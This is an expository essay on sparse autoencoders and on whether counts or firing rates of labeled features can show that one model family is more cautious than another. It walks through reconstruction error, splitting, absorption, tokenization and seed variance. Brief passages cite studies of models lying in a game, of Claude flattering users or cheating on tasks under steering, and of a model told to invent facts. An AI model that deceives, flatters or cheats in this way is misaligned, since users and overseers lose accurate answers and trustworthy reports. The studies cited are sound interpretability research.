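# Can feature statistics support comparisons of dispositions across model families?

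## Features, dictionaries and dispositions

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a language model as it turns input text into output text. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units called features. A second language model can then write a short label for each feature, such as "legal disclaimers" or "expressions of doubt". With labeled features for two models, someone might count the features about risk in a Llama model and in a Qwen model, or measure how often those features are active, and conclude that one model is more careful than the other. Any number computed over features is a feature statistic, and many assumptions must hold before it can tell us about how a model behaves.

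### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. Each layer computes an update from the lists it receives and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, and researchers usually attach sparse autoencoders to it.

The lists differ in length from model to model, so one model's list can't be subtracted from another's. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, while Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*). Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the 500th number in one model to mean the same thing as the 500th number in another. This is why people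 who want to compare models look for features.

The single numbers are hard to interpret within one model too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its list has places by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across the whole list) and letting the directions overlap a little. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) present this as a hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions without deciding beforehand what they should mean.

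### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe a version with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a fixed offset learned in training. The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per feature, which turns the activation into a score for that feature. The TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has one column per feature, which is the feature's direction. Multiplying each remaining score by its feature's direction and adding up the results gives $\hat{x}$, the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts both matrices over many tokens to make the squared distance $\lVert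 x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small.

The full set of features is called the dictionary, and the number of features is its width. Other versions replace the TopK rule. Templeton's group let any positive score through and added a training penalty on the total size of the scores. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes some that zero every score below a threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

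In an invented example, the activation is $x = (4, 3, 2, 1)$, the dictionary has six features, and $k$ is 3. The offset is zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each feature's score is the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction.

| Feature | Invented label | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooking | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
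| B | polite requests | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| C | kitchen equipment | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| D | expressions of doubt | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| E | dates | (0.6, 0, −0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| F | French words | (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |

Four times A plus three times B plus twice C gives $\hat{x} = (4, 3, 1.2, 1.6)$. The difference from the true activation is $(0, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$, which is exactly feature D. Its squared length is 1, against 30 for the activation itself. With $k$ set to 4, the reconstruction would be perfect and "expressions of doubt" would count as active on this token, even though the activation is the same. This is a problem for anyone planning to count expressions of doubt in two models, because the counts can depend on the chosen value of $k$.

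Researchers usually report reconstruction error as the share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained, which is the error divided by the error they would get from always guessing the average activation. In the toy case, where the average is zero, this share is one thirtieth. Real dictionaries leave more unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for two dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, each about 16,000 features wide. One leaves 23 percent unexplained with about 38 features active per token, and the other leaves 19 percent with about 76. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left at most 35 percent unexplained, with an average of fewer than 300 features active per token.

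The part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct affects the model's behavior. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget. They also found that, when the number of active features per token ($k$) is fixed, larger models in the same series need wider dictionaries to reach the same error, so dictionaries of equal width do not necessarily cover two models equally well.

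Dictionary width also affects which features there are to count. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. A single San Francisco feature in the narrowest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the widest dictionary, so the absence of a feature is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

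*Gemma Scope* calls the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that a model is supposed to contain. This report uses the more common word, "feature", to mean only a unit of a dictionary.

### Labels, firing, steering and families

To label a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents a public set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes this procedure. The label summarizes the text that activates the feature. It contains no information about what the model does next, which must be checked separately.

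A feature fires on a token when its value there is above zero. Under the TopK rule, this means it is among the $k$ features the rule keeps. Its firing rate is the share of tokens, turns or answers in which it fires. The rate depends on the unit chosen. For example, a feature that fires once in every answer has a rate of 100 percent by answers and perhaps half a percent by tokens.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs:

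$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $h$ is the activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. The Qwen Team gave a Qwen3 model a story in modern Chinese to continue and turned up a feature for classical Chinese, and the continuation moved into a classical literary style. In a better-known case, Templeton's group held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that noticeable effects tend to require levels a feature would not normally reach. Steering can thus show that a direction is able to move the output. Whether it does so in ordinary use is less certain.

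A model family is a group of models from one developer with related data, architecture and training, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Two families differ in all of these, and in the dictionaries that researchers have trained for them.

### What a disposition is

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. The claim "Model P is cautious" is therefore incomplete without a range, which could be medical questions, investment advice, commands that delete files, or all of these.

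The research literature also uses "propensity", a near-synonym of "disposition". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use it for systematic tendencies in behavior, including biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment, and distinguish it from capability, which is what a system is able to do. They object to the common practice of reporting one overall rate, because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test and because a model's failure on a hard item may be counted as a tendency when the model was simply unable to do it.

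Their alternative places a tendency on a scale and marks, for each task, the range in which an agent does well. One item offers a certain $10, an even chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a timid agent and a reckless one both choose badly. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. It is reasonable to demand such predictions from any claimed disposition, including one inferred from features.

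A single answer is weak evidence of a model's disposition. *EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of value alignment, tested five language models, each under five prompts, one neutral and four that set up a persona, such as a utilitarian or a corporate one. The prompt accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21 percent. Something about each model persists across prompts, but testing a model in only one situation mostly measures the effect of that situation. The split presumably depends on how different the chosen personas were.

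Styles and values are both dispositions, but one can easily vary without the other. A style is how a model answers, including length, register and how often it hedges. A value concerns what the model treats as important, and it shows when two considerations conflict. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines values as socially shared normative standards for guiding behavior. It includes test items in ten contexts for each of its 28 propensities.

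A hypothetical claim that model P is more cautious than model Q could be about style or values, depending on the evidence. If the evidence is that P writes "perhaps" and "consult a professional" more often, the claim is about style, because P could hedge in every sentence and still advise a user to put all their savings into one company. If P abandons a quick fix to a database because the database has no backup, while Q goes ahead, the claim is closer to one about values.

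### Representing something and being disposed to it

A model has the concept of caution if it can explain what caution is, and its activations represent caution as a topic while it reads a safety manual. It can do both, and also give one cautious answer, without having any particular tendency to be cautious.

Deception is a harder case because feature counts are easy to misread as evidence that a model is deceptive. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that P's dictionary has 200 features with labels about deception and Q's has 50. These features fire on text about lying, including novels, fraud reports and court records, and a model would need them to notice that an email to its user is a scam. P may be better at spotting deception rather than more deceptive. The Qwen Team similarly picked out features that fire on toxic text and used them to classify text as toxic. Few people would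 conclude that a model with good features for classifying toxic text must write such text itself.

Templeton and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. When they asked Claude about itself, features related to dangerous AI became active, but they note that the model might use such a feature to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. Inactive features can also be misread. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a small, preliminary study, found that features with automatic labels about deception mostly stayed inactive while models lied in a game.

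There is a theoretical reason to expect the gap. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which pretraining (the long first stage, on a huge body of text) teaches a model many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The model can then represent swindlers and worriers without being disposed to act like either. If the account is right, it matters whether a dictionary comes from a model before or after post-training. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have not been post-trained, so a count of the features in their dictionaries would describe something closer to the full range of personas than to the assistant that users meet.

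Experiments on refusal support the distinction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied four open models and found that they represent moral content broadly, but the decision to refuse can draw on only part of it. That part seems to vary by family. In OLMo-3, from the research institute Ai2, refusal depends mainly on a narrow representation of harm, while in Llama it appears to draw on moral content more widely. Only the OLMo-3 result comes from a full causal test, so the difference between families is tentative. It suggests that two models could have much the same moral features and still refuse different requests.

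Even a feature that affects behavior may not amount to a disposition. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts the evidence that altering representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes how often the model flatters its users or cheats on tasks. But Zare denies that this amounts to character, which would have to remain stable under disturbance, in unfamiliar situations and when incentives change. A comparison of two models also requires this stability, but it does not require some of Zare's other conditions, such as a body to regulate, which concern whether a machine could have a character of its own.

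### The chain of premises

In the invented claim about P and Q, someone reports that features with labels about caution fire on 4 percent of the tokens in P's answers and 2 percent of those in Q's, and concludes that P is more cautious. The conclusion follows only if six premises hold.

1. The dictionaries capture the two models comparably. If P's is wider, or rebuilds more of the activation, the difference may lie in the dictionaries. Public ones vary a lot, even for a single family: He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models reading educational web pages, whereas the Qwen Team used mostly base models and in-house text. Two dictionaries of the very same model can also disagree.
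2. The labels are right. A feature labeled "caution" might really respond to the word "however".
3. The features correspond. P's caution features may cover medical warnings and Q's may cover road safety, in which case the two percentages measure different things. Lan and colleagues note earlier findings that separately trained dictionaries share some features and differ in many others.
4. The statistic measures use and not mere presence. A feature can exist in a dictionary and hardly ever fire, or fire only because the user's question mentioned a danger. The claim needs features that are at work while the model composes its own answers.
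5. Use drives behavior. Strong activity is an unreliable guide to this. On one prompt about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, which Templeton's group admit is a somewhat cherry-picked example, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most.
6. The behavior holds across the stated situations, including ones that nobody used to find the features.

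Each later step of a comparison tests one of these links. For example, training a second dictionary on P shows how large a difference can arise when the model is the same, and steering tests the fifth premise. Some designs make a link easier to defend. Researchers can train one dictionary on both models together, for instance, so that the features correspond from the start.

If each of the six links had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a 53 percent chance of holding. If any link fails, the 4 percent and 2 percent figures are no longer a reason to believe that P is more cautious than Q, though P may still be.

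## Choosing what to count

Suppose P and Q each have a dictionary of 32,768 features, and a labeling model gives labels about caution, such as "medical disclaimers" or "warnings before irreversible steps", to 360 of P's features and 240 of Q's. (These figures are invented, like the firing rates of 4 and 2 percent above.) Someone could report that P has one and a half times as many caution features as Q, that caution features make up 1.1 percent of P's dictionary and 0.7 percent of Q's, or that P's caution features fire twice as often in its answers. All three comparisons put P ahead, but only the firing rates describe something P does.

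### Five candidate statistics

| Statistic | What it estimates | Bearing on a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels on a theme | How finely the dictionary divides the theme | Very little |
| Share of the dictionary | The same, relative to a width that the researcher chose | Very little |
| Firing rate on shared text | How often the theme is active while the model reads | Indirect, but useful as a baseline |
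| Firing rate on the model's own answers | How often the theme is active while the model writes | The closest of the five |
| Total activation | Frequency and strength together, in units peculiar to one model and dictionary | Some, within a single model |

When P and Q read the same passages, a gap between them can't come from the wording. But a model can recognize danger in a text without being careful itself. The models' own answers are better evidence of how careful they are, although P and Q then produce different texts, so the gap partly reflects what each wrote about. Both rates are worth computing. If P's caution features fire twice as often as Q's in the answers, and also twice as often when both models read the same cookbook, the gap in the answers probably comes from more sensitive features rather than greater care.

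### The inventory depends on the dictionary

Wider dictionaries tend to have several narrow features where smaller ones have a single broad feature. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, which has one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". They don't consider this harmful in itself, since both features are easy to find, but it is a serious problem for anyone counting features.

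The San Francisco features of Claude 3 Sonnet show how much the choice between count and share matters. From the narrowest dictionary to the widest, all trained on the same model, the number of San Francisco features grew elevenfold, while their share of the dictionary fell by about two thirds.

A dictionary has no single correct width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that some features in a larger dictionary nearly duplicate those in a smaller one, while others are new. It concludes that the choice of size is subjective. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), likewise distinguishes the width researchers set from the unknown number of features in the model. If we report a feature count as a share of the dictionary, we are therefore dividing by a number that doesn't measure anything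 about the model.

Giving P and Q dictionaries of equal width doesn't solve this. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 features on three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B, after the models had learned facts about made-up authors. They then suppressed the features most specific to one author and divided the damage to the model's predictions about that author by the damage to its predictions about the others. In GPT-2 Large, this ratio rose from 1.08 with the narrowest dictionary to 5.52 with the widest. In GPT-2 Small, it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. Extra width thus helped to separate topics in GPT-2 Large but not in GPT-2 Small, and matching the width to the length of each model's activations did not remove the difference. These are small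 models and the test concerned facts, so the size of the effect for styles or values is unknown.

P may therefore have 120 more caution features than Q only because its dictionary has separate features for warnings about drugs, ladders and loans, while Q's has one feature for warnings.

### The same inventory, used differently

Even a perfect inventory of features could miss a real difference in behavior. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, then applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from pretraining data to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the chat model replaced the base model. Features learned from a base model therefore still describe its chat version well, even though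 the two can behave differently.

The two versions differed in which features were active. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens on which the versions' activations diverged substantially, which were 13 to 17 percent of all tokens, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Each version has 100 active features per token, so the two shared between 18 and 67 of them.

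To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, they then ranked the features in the base and chat versions by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 appeared on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat version's 64 features from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100 percent to about 10. Removing a direction built from the base version's list lowered it only to about 70. The two lists are not perfectly comparable because only the chat model received the requests inside a chat template, so some features may have responded to the format.

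I take this as strong evidence against counting labels.

The base and chat versions share one dictionary here, so any count of refusal features is the same for both, yet only the chat version reliably refuses. Two families could also differ in which features they have, and other researchers have reported features that seem to appear only after fine-tuning. But a statistic that doesn't distinguish a base model from its chat version is unlikely to rank P and Q correctly by caution.

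The simplest measure of use counts a token as cautious if any caution feature fires on it. This corrects for most splitting, since eleven narrow features together cover roughly what one broad feature did. But it also biases the comparison toward the model with more caution features. Suppose each caution feature fires wrongly on one token in 40,000, independently of the others. P's 360 features would then mark 0.9 percent of its tokens as cautious and Q's 240 would mark 0.6 percent, even if neither model expressed any caution. Running both models on neutral text, such as train timetables, gives an estimate of this background rate.

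### Features that fail to fire

Firing rates can also be too low. Chanin and colleagues examined a Gemma feature that seemed to fire on tokens beginning with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. After they removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs the general one.

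Absorption follows from how dictionaries are trained. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that represents the word and its first letter separately needs two active features. If the feature for "short" also includes the direction for initial S, one active feature gives an equally good reconstruction. Training favors this solution because it rewards having few active features. In a toy model with four known concepts, the dictionary recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the feature for the broader concept stopped firing whenever the narrower concept was present.

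The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and several for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where the general feature fires weakly or where several features absorb it together.

A general feature for warnings might fail to fire on "ask your pharmacist" because a feature for pharmacies has absorbed that case. If the pharmacy feature's label doesn't mention caution, the warning isn't counted. How many warnings the count misses depends on their subject, so it could miss more from a model that mostly gives medical warnings than from one that mostly gives financial warnings.

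Researchers can check how much the chosen features miss by collecting passages that people have judged to be cautious and measuring what share the features catch, separately for P and Q. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations, to see what share is achievable. None of the Gemma dictionaries matched the probes at identifying first letters. The choice of dictionary can help somewhat. *HiPACE* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Matryoshka dictionaries, where smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones, did best with a moderate number of active features. Chanin and colleagues doubt that adjusting width or sparsity alone will be enough.

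### What counts as active

A dictionary's sparsity setting, the number of features it allows to be active per token, affects every firing rate. In Gemma dictionaries with few active features, the first-letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many cases. The first-letter features caught more cases in dictionaries with many active features, but also raised more false alarms.

Allowing too few features to be active at once can also change what each one represents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves this for a dictionary that must describe two concepts with two features, only one of which can be active at a time. When the concepts occur together, a feature that points at one misses the other completely, while a feature halfway between them can rebuild both, so training favors blends. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds similar blending when a dictionary has too few features in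 total and the concepts are correlated. Caution and politeness often occur together, so a "caution" feature from such a dictionary might be partly a politeness feature.

Public dictionaries for different families don't define firing in the same way. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses Gemma dictionaries in which each feature has its own learned threshold, and Qwen and Llama dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest scores (TopK). With a threshold, a caution feature fires if its score is high enough. With TopK, it can fail to fire because other features scored higher, and every token gets the same number of active features. The best remedy is to train both dictionaries with the same rule and settings. Failing that, researchers can repeat the comparison at several values of $k$ and drop the claim if the order of P and Q changes.

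Weak activations also complicate the count. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, points out that most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strong activations. Researchers could count only activations above, say, half of a feature's own maximum, as long as they choose the cutoff before looking at the results.

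Total activation gives strong firings more weight, but its units aren't comparable between models. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, reports a feature in Gemma 3 4B and another in Llama 3.1 8B that seem to have the same function. Both fire in every sample where the model plays a janitor, with an average peak of 341 in Gemma and 1.04 in Llama. Because the units differ, this ratio of over 300 doesn't measure how absorbed one model is in the role compared with the other.

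Part of a gap in total activation between models comes from differences in the scale of their activations. Galichin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each model's activations. Part can also come from the dictionaries, because training penalties on the size of the scores shrink them. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this shrinkage as the ratio of rebuilt to original magnitude, where 1 means no shrinkage. Rescaling the activations doesn't correct for differences between dictionaries, so total activation is best kept for comparisons within one model.

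### Layer and training text

The counts depend on the layer as much as on the width. Danilov and colleagues applied the same selection procedure at layers 9, 17 and 22 of Gemma, which has 34 layers. They found 5, 48 and 36 features that affect tone, and 2, 24 and 42 that introduce a subject such as teaching or machinery. Comparing layer 9 of one model with layer 17 of an identical model could therefore show a nearly tenfold difference in tone features.

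Researchers usually match layers by relative depth, for example by comparing the layers about halfway up each model. This is sensible but only a convention. Hatua and colleagues found large differences between layers and no pattern that held across their four models. A result that appears at early, middle and late layers is much more convincing than one from a single pair of layers.

The text used to train a dictionary affects how well it covers the text under study. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained dictionaries only on the assistant's side of conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B, and the reconstruction error was 1.5 to 3 times as large on the user's side. If P's dictionary is trained on chats and Q's on web pages, Q's may describe chat answers less well. Researchers should ideally train both dictionaries on the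 same text, and should at least report each dictionary's reconstruction error on the answers they compare.

### Tokens, answers and turns

Model families also split text into tokens differently. Suppose a text is 1,000 tokens long for P and 1,250 for Q, and a caution feature fires 20 times in each model, once for each of 20 warnings. The rate per token is 20/1,000, or 2.0 percent, for P and 20/1,250, or 1.6 percent, for Q, and the difference comes entirely from the tokenizer. If the text has 5,000 characters, both models have 4 firings per 1,000 characters.

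Dividing by the number of text characters is not always the right correction, however. One of the Gemma features in the persona study is active on 1 to 3 percent of tokens, while another stays active through whole stretches of a character's speech, on 21 to 43 percent of tokens. For a feature like the second, a finer tokenizer adds tokens both inside and outside the active stretches, so the share of active tokens hardly changes, but the number of firings per text character rises. It helps to look at how a feature fires before deciding what to divide by.

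Another option is the share of answers in which a feature fires at least once. This share depends less on the tokenizer, but it rises with the number of chances the feature has to fire. Danilov and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on 40 percent of individual pronouns. In a sample with two pronouns, it fires at least once with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, so they raised their cutoff for pronouns. Long answers likewise give a feature more chances to fire than short ones.

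Der and colleagues avoid much of this by changing what the dictionary learns from. They average the activations over all the tokens $T$ in one turn of a conversation,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

and train the dictionary to rebuild that average. Details that vary from token to token largely cancel out, and what persists through the turn, such as its topic or tone, remains. Their dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active per turn, whether the turn is one sentence or several pages.

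In one example, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged dictionary had active features for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary dictionary had only features for digits and arithmetic. The researchers chose this example by hand, but they also ran tests on 2,000 turns. A Claude model judged which lists of feature labels described a turn more fully, and the turn-averaged list was judged fuller in 88 percent of its comparisons. The ordinary features were better for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, with 95 percent correct against 74 when each feature was represented by its highest activation. Ordinary features are good at identifying a text by its details, but a fuller description of the whole answer is more useful for studying a style or a value.

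The evidence comes from one model, and language models both wrote and judged the labels. One judge's preference for turn-averaged features disappeared when the researchers supplied the beginning of its reply. An existing dictionary can't be reused on averaged activations, where the ordinary one had more than three times the error of the turn-averaged one. Averaging may also hide a single sentence of warning in a long answer, even if that sentence is what makes the answer cautious.

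### Testing thousands of features

Suppose a researcher tests each of P's 32,768 features for a difference between risky and harmless requests, at the 5 percent significance level. If no feature responds to risk, the tests will produce $0.05 \times 32{,}768$, or about 1,640, false alarms on average. About 18 of these would be among the 360 caution features, and they would look like a real finding.

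The strictest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each feature has to pass a threshold of about 0.0000015. Danilov and colleagues used it when they compared conversations turn by turn. With thousands of features it will miss many weak effects, so researchers who only want a shortlist often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list. They can also choose features using half of the prompts and test them on the other half. For P and Q, it is even simpler to fix the set of 360 caution features in advance and test their combined rate once.

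None of these corrections helps if the sample size is wrong. Tokens from the same answer are not independent observations, because an answer that begins with a warning tends to stay cautious. The test should treat each prompt as one observation.

### Contrasts within each model

Many of the distortions above affect all of a model's answers in much the same way, so a comparison of two conditions inside one model removes a good part of them. Let $u$ be how often the model really draws on caution, and let $c$ be a factor that depends on the dictionary and the tokenizer. If the measured rate is $r = c\,u$, then

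$$\frac{r_{\text{risky}}}{r_{\text{harmless}}} = \frac{c\,u_{\text{risky}}}{c\,u_{\text{harmless}}} = \frac{u_{\text{risky}}}{u_{\text{harmless}}}$$

and $c$ drops out. Researchers can then compare P's ratio with Q's. In the invented example, half of the answers might respond to risky requests and half to harmless ones:

| Model | Risky requests | Harmless requests | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
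| P | 4.4% | 3.6% | 0.8 points | 1.2 |
| Q | 3.2% | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 4.0 |

P's overall rate is still 4 percent and Q's is still 2, but Q's rate is four times as high on risky subjects as on harmless ones, while P's is nearly the same on both. P may hedge about everything, or its features may fire too easily. A constant rate of mistaken firings would distort the ratio of the risky rate to the harmless rate but cancel out of the difference between them. Here both the ratio and the difference are larger for Q. Absorption doesn't cancel out of either if it affects risky subjects more than harmless ones.

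In the persona study, Danilov and colleagues applied this design to Gemma, which responded as its usual assistant, played one of four characters, or wrote a story. They kept features that were active often enough, distinguished between these settings, and mostly persisted through small changes to the prompt's wording. They then used a steering test to remove features without a consistent effect. Of the 11,755 to 31,357 features active at each layer, between 108 and 225 remained. At the three layers, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of these with the role-played characters, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

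They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, using an independently trained dictionary about twice as wide. Between 274 and 417 features passed the corresponding selection at each layer. The wider dictionary might account for the whole difference from Gemma, so the higher raw count doesn't show that Llama has more machinery for personas. The contrast was much the same as in Gemma. Assistant and role-play shared 45, 27 and 34 features, while assistant and stories shared 0, 2 and 4.

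The study also found a possible difference between the models. In each model, the researchers tracked a feature linked to speaking as a character and measured its activity relative to that model's own role-play average, which avoids comparing 341 with 1.04 directly. They then simulated users who kept up a strong emotion over ten turns. Gemma's feature was highly active from the first turn, whereas Llama's started at zero and reached its role-play level by the fourth. This was a small pilot, with 12 emotional conversations per model. The researchers also used opening prompts that had already activated the feature in Gemma, which partly explains its high activity at the start. In three of the conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals even though its feature was active.

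Researchers can also identify relevant features by contrasting a model's behavior under different instructions, without relying on feature labels. Der and colleagues instructed Qwen either to invent facts confidently or to admit uncertainty, and ranked features by the ratio of their activity under the two instructions. They left out features active in more than 20 percent of ordinary turns. When activity was averaged over each turn, the top feature was 45 times as active under the instruction to invent facts. Its label described an assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain events, so a researcher choosing features by label would probably have counted it as a sign of honesty.

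## Measuring how much two dictionaries of the same model differ

Every figure for P and Q so far comes from one dictionary per model. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a new seed produces a different dictionary even when the model, the training text and all other settings stay the same. Researchers therefore need to know how much two dictionaries of P differ before they compare P with Q. That difference is the noise floor, and a gap between the two models means little unless it is clearly larger.

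Suppose researchers train three dictionaries for each model, label them all in the same way and count the caution labels. (These figures are invented too.)

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 360 | 290 | 420 | 357 | 65 |
| Q | 240 | 330 | 270 | 280 | 46 |

P is still ahead on average, by 77 labels. The standard error of this difference, which is how much it would typically vary if the researchers repeated everything with new seeds, is

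$$\sqrt{\frac{65^2}{3} + \frac{46^2}{3}} \approx 46$$

The difference is 1.7 standard errors. With three dictionaries per model, it would have to reach about 2.9 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −57 to 210, so P may have somewhat fewer caution features than Q or many more. The original comparison of 360 with 240 looked convincing only because it used one dictionary per model and so couldn't show how much the count varies between dictionaries.

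If the true difference is 77 and the spread stays the same, the researchers need about ten dictionaries per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. More prompts won't help, because the count of labels doesn't depend on the prompts. Firing rates do depend on them, but extra prompts can't remove the error that comes from the dictionary, so the researchers should also recompute the rates of 4 and 2 percent with every seed. The labeling model may also add variation, which the researchers can measure by labeling one dictionary twice.

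### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Two dictionaries with the same number of caution labels may still contain different features. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one has no connection with feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair features by direction. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

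The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For two dictionaries of $F$ features, with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, this is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{dec}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They call a feature shared if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines, $c^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ and $c^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$, are at least 0.7. The shared fraction is then

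$$S = \frac{1}{F}\,\#\big\{\, i : \pi_{\mathrm{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\mathrm{enc}}(i),\; c^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \ge 0.7,\; c^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \ge 0.7 \,\big\}$$

The mean maximum cosine is simpler, because each feature just takes its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary:

$$M = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

In an invented example, one dictionary has separate features for drug warnings and ladder warnings, while the other has a general warning feature and a loan feature. The drug feature has a cosine of 0.9 with the general feature and 0.5 with the loan feature. For the ladder feature, the cosines are 0.8 and 0.1. The general feature is the nearest neighbor of both, so $M$ is 0.85. A one-to-one pairing can use the general feature only once. The highest average is then 0.65, from pairing ladders with the general feature and drugs with loans. In practice, Paulo and Belrose found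 little difference between the two approaches.

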